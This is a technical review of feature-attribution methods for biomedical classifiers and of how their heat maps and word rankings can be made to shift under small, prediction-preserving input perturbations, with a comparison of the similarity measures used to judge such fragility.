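# Fragility of feature-attribution explanations under adversarial input perturbations in biomedical classifiers

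## Feature attributions in biomedical classifiers

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Medical researchers apply these methods to classifiers, programs that assign a patient's scan, notes or test results to a category such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The scores for one input form an attribution map. For an image, this is usually a saliency map or heat map, an overlay with warm colours where the pixels mattered most. A small, deliberate change to the input can rearrange the scores while the predicted category stays the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this fragility as well documented in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics.

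Attribution maps are common in medical research. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes the saliency map as the most widely used explanation method in radiology. It cites a systematic review of diagnostic-accuracy studies that found 490 radiology studies, published between January 2016 and January 2021, that used end-to-end deep learning. Of these, 179 (37%) included some kind of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. The 37% figure covers research papers and every kind of explanation, so it does not show how many hospital products display heat maps today.

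### Class scores and gradients

A classifier takes numbers as input. A chest radiograph already consists of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and so does a row of laboratory values such as sodium, creatinine and white-cell count. For a discharge summary (the report a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves), software replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

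In each case the classifier receives a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. The predicted class is the one with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many attribution methods work on the raw scores. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw scores for generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of the other classes fall.

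The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the class score changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and the others stay put. In a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the derivatives are just the weights $w_i$, the same for every patient. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one input a linear function approximates it:

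$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the input. The derivatives now differ from patient to patient. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train the network, computes them all in one backward pass.

### Attributions computed from gradients

The simple gradient scores each feature by the size of its derivative, $\phi_i = |\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. For a word, one has to combine the derivatives across its embedding into a single number, for instance by adding them up. The resulting score measures sensitivity, so a high score for potassium means that the class score would change quickly if potassium were slightly different, not that this patient's actual potassium contributed much to the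 class score.

Input times gradient is an attempt at the contribution:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear classifier, the gradient multiplied by the input is exactly the term $w_i x_i$ that the feature adds to the score. However, this multiplication gives zero attribution to any feature whose value is zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as zero, the attribution map can never highlight the ball. Radiographs raise the same problem because air appears dark, so a pocket of air around a collapsed lung could receive almost no attribution even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

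Both methods also give misleading attributions where the class score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a risk score rose with lactate up to some level and then stayed constant, lactate would get no credit for the sickest patients.

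Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects derivatives along a route instead of at a single point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

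Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the patient and the baseline.

Attribution scores can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The usual baseline is a black image for image inputs and an embedding of zeros for text. Laboratory values have no such natural choice, since no living patient has a sodium level of zero, but the population average is one option. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of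 scores are correct relative to their baselines.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it does so unit by unit inside the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the reference and once on the patient, and record how far the activation of each unit differs between the two. Local rules then divide the difference $\Delta t$ at a unit among the units that feed it, under the condition

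$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

where $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the share assigned to input $i$. Dividing a share by $\Delta x_i$ gives a multiplier, a kind of derivative over a finite step. The multipliers combine across layers in the way that derivatives do under the chain rule, so a single backward pass carries the shares down to the input. For a unit with one input and a non-linear response, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$.

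Input times gradient and DeepLIFT give different scores for a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess. Input times gradient gives the feature a score of 0 just below the threshold and 10.1 at an input of 10.1. At that input, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives 0.1, which matches the unit's output. However, Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function for every input but receive different DeepLIFT scores.

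SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. With $M_c(x)$ for the gradient map of class $c$, and $\eta_k$ for random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula is

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_k)$$

Smilkov and colleagues preferred the results with noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth. If the maps keep their positive and negative signs, Sarpong and Commey show that the average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, so it describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

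Grad-CAM, the method behind many radiology heat maps, takes derivatives with respect to an internal layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter $k$ in a layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the derivative of the class score over all $Z$ cells of each feature map, and use the averages as weights:

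$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, 14 by 14 cells in two standard networks, and software stretches it to fit the image. The map can therefore mark the lower left lung but cannot trace the edge of a small nodule.

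### Attention weights

Some text classifiers contain numbers that already look like an attribution. In a network with attention, each position $i$ in the discharge summary has an internal vector $h_i$, and a small sub-network turns the vectors into weights that add up to one:

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

The matrices $W_h$ and $W_q$ and the vector $v$ are learned in training, and $q$ is a query vector. The classifier bases its prediction on the attention-weighted average of the $h_i$. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) applied attention to discharge summaries. Its model, CAML, assigns billing and diagnosis codes and picks out the passages relevant to them. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) notes that a variant, DR-CAML, has over six million learned parameters.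 That is too many for a person to interpret one by one, so highlighted phrases are an appealing way to explain its predictions.

Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a classifier's prediction. The vector $h_i$ usually carries information from neighbouring words too, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that in a recurrent network a word can influence the output by routes that bypass attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting each word. The weights often failed to correlate with the gradient scores, and quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that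 such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises this exchange. It seems safest to read attention weights as a record of one step in the computation.

### Attributions computed by altering the input

Perturbation-based methods change or remove features and observe the model's output. Because they don't need access to the model's internals, they work on any classifier, including the decision-tree models common for laboratory data.

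LIME fits a simple model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the case by parts that a person can recognise: the words of a note, or patches of similar pixels in an image, called superpixels. The program makes many altered copies with random parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches, and asks the classifier for a prediction on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the classifier's outputs $f$, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original:

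$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain, and $\pi_x(z)$ weights $z$ by its closeness to $x$. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the number of parts in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

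SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(T)$ be the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in a subset $T$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

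$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|! \, (d - |T| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction from learning feature $i$ after the features in $T$. The fraction in front averages that change over every order of learning the features. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to $\phi_i = w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so a creatinine value at the population average scores zero and a higher value scores in proportion to the excess.

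With 20 laboratory values there are more than a million subsets, so software estimates the sum. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the sample covers every subset. It also has to fill in the features outside $T$, commonly by drawing them from other patients as if features were independent. Features seldom are independent. For example, creatinine and urea tend to rise together in kidney disease, but this shortcut can pair a very high value of one with a normal value of the other. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP sample at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different attributions.

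These methods do not estimate one common quantity, and their scores call for different readings.

| Method | Question its scores answer |
|---|---|
| Simple gradient | How fast would the class score change if this feature changed slightly? |
| Input times gradient | What would this feature add to the score if the classifier were linear, with its present slopes? |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline builds up through this feature along the straight path? |
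| DeepLIFT | How much of the difference from the reference do the layer-by-layer rules assign to this feature? |
| SmoothGrad | How fast does the class score change with this feature, on average over noisy copies? |
| Grad-CAM | Which coarse regions contain patterns that raise the class score? |
| Attention weights | How heavily did one layer weight the internal vector at this position? |
| LIME | How much does the presence of this part matter in a linear imitation of the classifier near this case? |
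| SHAP | How far does learning this value move the expected prediction, averaged over all orders? |

Two attribution methods can disagree without either having malfunctioned. Suppose a risk score equals the smaller of two rescaled laboratory values, the patient's values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the first value, because only the smaller value limits the score. The Shapley value attributes half to each, because raising either one alone leaves the score at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function as an example and admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Methods can also disagree widely on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A fair test of stability therefore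 has to compare explanations produced by the same method.

### What clinicians and auditors hope to learn

The most direct use of feature attributions is to identify which finding drove a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. The scores concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive at the rims and negative in the interiors. The researchers suggested that retina specialists could use such maps to settle borderline grades and get ideas for further testing. A map can therefore also direct a reader to a part of the image that deserves another look.

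Auditors use feature attributions to look for shortcuts, cues that happen to accompany the disease in the hospital's records and can let a classifier score well on test data. Aktas and colleagues describe classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on signs that a radiograph came from a portable machine or a particular institution, and classifiers for pneumothorax (air around the lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. An auditor can spot the pneumothorax shortcut when a heat map highlights the drain. In tabular data, the shortcut can be a single column. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, an error that is hard to see in the raw data but easy to see in a list of top features. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of medical imaging, Fayaz, Hagsong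 and colleagues (2026) also count exposing spurious correlations among the main reasons to want explanations.

Not every shortcut will show up this way. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that switching image patches on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. A contrast setting specific to one hospital's scanner would pose the same difficulty.

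The law puts some pressure on organisations to explain their algorithms, though perhaps less than people assume. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, wrote that European data-protection law obliges organisations to explain an algorithm's output on demand. Aktas and colleagues read the same law more narrowly. In their view, it creates no universal right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. They add that the EU AI Act's individual right to explanation does not apply to medical devices.

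Auditing a classifier for shortcuts depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A clinician looking at a heat map can judge its plausibility more easily than its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to an expert, whether or not it is faithful.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Research on fragile explanations grew out of an older problem with predictions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker usually finds the alteration by solving a constrained optimisation problem, as Jin and colleagues describe: make the model's error as large as possible while keeping the change small. A common way to define "small" is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single feature.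 The attacker then looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\text{class}(x + \delta) \neq \text{class}(x), \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

On a radiograph with brightness values from 0 to 255, a perturbation budget of 2 means each pixel can change by at most two grey levels, which a radiologist would be unlikely to notice.

Such tiny shifts can still be enough because they add up. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival, $S_c(x) - S_k(x)$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers $m$, the linear approximation puts the loss at

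$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels contributes 50,176 terms to that sum. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of this kind, while projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel change that exceeds the budget.

The perturbation limit has to be adapted for other kinds of data. Laboratory values come in different units, so a single $\epsilon$ makes sense only after rescaling. A word cannot shift by a fraction, so an attacker altering a discharge summary swaps or misspells words, with a limit on how many may change. An attack on an explanation can use the same kind of search and the same budget, but it tries to change the attribution map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same.

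## What makes an explanation fragile, and how change is measured

An attribution map is fragile if someone can alter the input so slightly that a person would not notice, keep the predicted class, and still get a substantially different map. This definition comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at a conference in 2019 and gave later attacks their starting point. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the attribution map of input $x$, and $D$ for some measure of how much two maps differ. The attacker then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

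$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

A $\delta$ that meets both constraints is a prediction-preserving perturbation. The formula sets no threshold for how large $D$ must be to count as a substantial change, so fragility is a matter of degree, and whether an explanation is judged fragile depends on the choice of $D$.

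Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ features that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the combined score inside a region the attacker chose in advance. In one example, the network correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the perturbation, but the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck.

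The search works like projected gradient descent, taking 300 steps that each aim to increase $D$. From all the steps, it keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original class. Because the map already consists of derivatives, the search needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLUs. The researchers therefore replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network.

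They attacked the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet and 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. As a baseline, they randomly shifted every pixel up or down by the full budget. At a budget of 8 grey levels, this noise alone left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced this overlap far more than the noise did, and by about the same amount as each other. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. Maps for the much smaller images in the CIFAR-10 dataset changed less, which fits the researchers' view that fragility grows with the number of pixels.

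Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 2% of their pixels, so a 30% overlap means the noisy maps kept a good deal of the original. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, and found that this distance best matched the visible changes in the maps. By that measure, random noise shifted importance locally but left the overall shape of the map mostly unchanged.

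A simple gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the perturbation. In their view, the maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at the two points.

### What does not count as fragility

Attacks that change the prediction are a separate case. If a classifier switches from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", its map should change because it is explaining a different prediction. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that classifies such attacks, distinguishes prediction-preserving attacks from explanation-preserving ones, in which the attacker changes the diagnosis but keeps the reassuring heat map. The catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction. Noppel points out that making maps more stable can help an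 explanation-preserving attacker.

The requirement of an unchanged class is also rather loose, since a two-class model can drop from 99% to 51% confidence without changing its answer. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore propose comparing maps only between inputs whose class scores are close:

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \tau, \qquad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

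Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input, and $\tau$ and $\rho$ are fixed limits. The extra condition is sensible, but the researchers deliberately chose a high limit in their experiments. In their example images, the raw score can change by up to 5. If the other scores don't change, a shift of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the class by about 148, so the condition restricted the altered inputs less than it could have.

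*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) also found that attribution methods disagree on ImageNet photographs. Such disagreement involves no change to the input, so we cannot infer from it how any one method would respond to a slightly different photograph.

Attribution scores can change even when the input does not. LIME and Kernel SHAP vary randomly from run to run, and the settings a user chooses also affect the scores. *SAM* (2020) examined how sensitive attribution maps are to such settings, and *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduced MeTFA, a procedure to measure and reduce the randomness. Anyone testing LIME for fragility should first run it several times on the patient's unaltered data, because a perturbation matters only if it changes the scores more than a new random seed does.

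Someone who controls the model can also tamper with it so that genuine inputs receive misleading explanations, which is a separate security problem.

### Who could alter an input

The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues requires the network's gradients, which in practice means access to its weights. Noppel calls an attacker with this knowledge a white-box adversary. The obvious candidates are insiders, such as staff at the vendor or at a hospital that runs the software locally, but outsiders may also qualify if the classifier is a published network that anyone can download. The attacker does not need to see the image. Noppel gives the example of tampered hardware, in which a sensor adds a pattern to whatever it records.

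An attack can succeed with less access. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions. They call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker uses the model's outputs and gradients but has no training data and cannot change the model. Alterations made against one version of CLIP also changed the maps of other versions, though less strongly. An attacker might therefore prepare an image using a public model related to the real target.

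*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a black-box attack that needs no gradients, only the model's predictions and explanations. The attacker finds the model's second most likely class for the original image, takes an image that the model confidently places in that class, and faintly blends that image's most important pixels into the original, all in one step. The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet and measured the change in the explanation map as a percentage of the original map's total score. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

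The attack's effect depended heavily on the network. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, blending in the top 10% of pixels by importance at 3% strength changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps (a combination of the two methods) by 72%, compared with 32% for Gaussian noise. The network's confidence moved by about one percentage point. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the attack changed the maps by 38% and noise changed them by 35% at the same settings. When the attacker blended in only the top 1% or 5% of pixels, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps slightly more than the attack did at every blending strength. The attack does require little access, but much of its effect on ResNet-18 came from simply disturbing the image.

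An attacker might manipulate an explanation to mislead a clinician. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that a manipulated map could misdirect a biopsy. Pesce and colleagues imagine a clinician who accepts a correct diagnosis but infers the wrong cause and so chooses the wrong treatment. Babadi and Karimipour describe a radiologist who doubts a correct pneumonia prediction because the heat map highlights an irrelevant region. They add that routine monitoring checks predictions, so the attack would raise no alarm. These scenarios are hypothetical, and an attacker who can alter a scan may often prefer to change the diagnosis itself.

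Unintended changes to the input are a more common concern. Ghorbani and colleagues mention measurement biases alongside adversaries, and their random baseline shows that random perturbations can also change which pixels rank highest. Natural corruptions such as compression, sensor noise and reduced contrast rarely change the input in the most damaging direction, but they affect scans every day. Suppose a patient has two nearly identical radiographs taken a week apart, both classified as pneumonia. If the heat map moves from one lobe to another, a doctor could read the shift as a change in the disease when only the noise has changed.

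### Overlap, rank and angle

An attack on a prediction succeeds if it changes the predicted class. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) notes that attacks on explanations have generally lacked such a clear test of success, and that the search ends when it runs out of options or reaches the perturbation limit. Researchers therefore report either the average similarity between maps or the share of attacks that push the similarity below some threshold, and both results depend on the similarity measure.

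A small example shows how much. Suppose a classifier uses five laboratory values, with these attribution scores before and after a perturbation:

| | Creatinine | Urea | Potassium | Sodium | Haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay in the top $k$ after the perturbation. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the top-$k$ sets before and after it, the overlap equals $|S_k \cap T_k| / k$. Creatinine and urea lead both lists, so the overlap for $k = 2$ is 1.00.

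Cosine similarity treats each map as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature, and measures the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(\tilde{x})\big) = \frac{\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(\tilde{x})}{\|\Phi(x)\| \, \|\Phi(\tilde{x})\|}$$

It gives 0.93 here, because large scores dominate the sum and they changed only modestly.

Rank correlations compare the order of the features and ignore their scores. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, which is 0.50 here. Kendall's is based on whether each pair of features keeps its order. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs that do, which is six out of ten here. The more usual form subtracts the proportion of reversed pairs from that figure, which gives 0.20.

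The same perturbation thus gives similarities from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the measure. For a doctor who reads only the top two values, the overlap of 1.00 is the relevant figure. Rank correlation weights the bottom of the list as heavily as the top, which is a serious drawback for images, where tens of thousands of background pixels may have scores near zero in a more or less arbitrary order.

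### Structure, place and rate of change

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, usually in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are mean pixel values, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and the small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by near-zero numbers. Identical images score 1. Pesce and colleagues used SSIM to check that an altered photograph still resembled the original, but researchers also use it to compare attribution maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that both SSIM and Spearman's correlation are sensitive to random noise in the maps. Unless the ranks of two maps are negatively related, the expected Spearman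 correlation is lowest when they are unrelated. A low value may therefore mean that the map has become noise, rather than that it now highlights a different organ.

Measures of spatial agreement compare where two maps place importance. They include the shift in the centre of mass and intersection over union, which is the number of highlighted cells that both maps share divided by the number highlighted in either. Babadi and Karimipour report intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, while the predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004. When both maps highlight the same number of cells, these values mean that roughly 62% to 71% of the highlighted cells stayed in place, so fewer than half moved. The maps moved considerably less on Flickr30k, where the values were 0.73 to 0.87.

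None of these measures takes account of how far the input moved. Attribution robustness, the opposite of fragility, does. One way to express it is the largest ratio of map change to input change near $x$:

$$K(x) = \max_{0 < \|\tilde{x} - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(\tilde{x}) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|}$$

If $K$ is finite, the map can move by at most $K r$ within the radius $r$. Noppel shows that the reverse does not hold, because a map that jumps between two almost identical inputs can stay within a fixed limit on total change and still have an unbounded ratio of map change to input change. Some researchers compare only inputs with the same predicted class, while others compare all nearby inputs. Noppel also found that authors use the same phrase for different notions of robustness, so two papers that report "robust attributions" may have tested different things.

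Max-sensitivity is a simpler score that omits the division and takes the largest change in the attribution map for any perturbation within the radius. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) estimates it from 50 sampled perturbations per image. Fifty samples will almost certainly miss the worst perturbation of an image with thousands of pixels, so the estimate is better for measuring sensitivity to natural noise than to a deliberate attack.

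Kiourti and colleagues object that such scores mix the effects of the attribution method and the classifier. They trained two versions of a chest X-ray classifier, one with 94.5% accuracy and one with 76.5%. A standard sensitivity score ranked guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, third most robust on the more accurate classifier and last on the other. Their own score, which averages the map change over inputs with similar class scores, ranked the methods in the same order on both. A consistent order is useful for choosing a method, but a hospital that uses one method with one classifier needs to know how stable that combination is.

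### A heat map that shifts by a few pixels

If a heat map marks a thin vertical line and a perturbation shifts that line one pixel to the right, the top-k overlap is zero, even though a radiologist would see no difference. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that penalizing such small shifts exaggerates fragility. They found that random noise can appear to be as strong an attack as purpose-built attacks under the usual measures.

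Their remedy counts near misses. Let $N_w(T_k)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of some pixel in $T_k$. The tolerant overlap comes in two forms:

$$\frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

The left-hand form is the share of old top pixels that have a new one nearby, and the right-hand form is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. For one photograph of a flower, the plain overlap after an attack on integrated gradients was 0.14. With a tolerance of two pixels, the left-hand form gave 0.62 and the right-hand form gave 0.40. Much of the apparent change was therefore small local shifts, but there was also real change, since 60% of the new top pixels lay more than two pixels from any old one.

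On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a one-pixel tolerance raised the overlap from about 40% to above 90%. This increase probably overstates how similar the maps are, because the researchers used the top 100 pixels and an MNIST image has only 784. Widening each of the 100 into a block of nine can cover much of the image, so even unrelated maps would score well. A fair comparison would also report the overlap between two unrelated maps under the same tolerance.

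The right tolerance for a medical image depends on the finding. If software shrinks a chest radiograph 40 centimetres wide to 224 pixels across, two pixels cover about 3.6 millimetres. That distance hardly matters for pneumonia that fills a whole lobe, but it could matter for a nodule of about that size.

### A word replaced by its synonym

Text raises a similar problem, because an attacker has to replace words and the replacements appear in the explanation. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) compared several measures for ranked word lists and concluded that some are too sensitive to estimate stability accurately. In *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, Burger (2025) followed up with measures that give credit for synonyms.

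In one example, a patient writes about feeling "really sick" with a rash and being "worried". The attack changed "worried" to "alarmed", "sick" to "sickly" and "really" to "real". The explanation's top three words were rash, body and worried before the attack, and body, rash and alarmed afterwards. Most readers would call these nearly the same explanation. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two lists share by the number of distinct words in both, gave 0.40, because it treats "worried" and "alarmed" as unrelated.

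Burger's version replaces exact matching with a synonym score. For two lists $A$ and $B$ of equal length, the weighted index is

$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \text{Syn}(a, a')}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $a'$ is the word that replaced $a$, or $a$ itself if the attack left it alone. $\text{Syn}$ runs from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. A further option is to count each replaced pair as one word in the denominator, which raises the similarity again. In the rash example, the weighted index was 0.64.

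Burger applied the same idea to three other measures. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. The version of Kendall's measure in this paper counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words, so swapping the top two words already costs two mismatches. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap of the lists at every depth and gives the top positions more weight:

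$$\text{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p) \sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} \, \frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ is the first $d$ words of list $A$. At $p = 0.5$, the first position accounts for half the weight, and a higher $p$ spreads the weight further down the list.

The test data included patients' descriptions of their symptoms, 29 words long on average, and a classifier that suggests a diagnosis. For each measure, Burger ran an existing attack on 50 texts and counted a success when the similarity fell below a threshold. Burger then rescored the same altered texts with synonym weighting. With a threshold of 50% similarity, the success rates changed as follows:

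| Measure | Standard | Synonym-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall's measure | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.7$ | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

These explanations look highly unstable under the standard Jaccard index, but most look fairly stable under rank-biased overlap. Burger concludes that earlier claims of instability based on the Jaccard index or Spearman's footrule deserve suspicion, and that Kendall's measure is poorly suited to this task even when weighted.

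Some scores stay low after the correction. In another message, the attack changed "a lot of heartburn" to "a batch of indigestion". Heartburn had been the most important word, but indigestion ranked fifth, behind choking, vomit, eat and batch. Rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$ was 0.16 before weighting and 0.17 after, so the low score reflects a real reordering of the symptoms.

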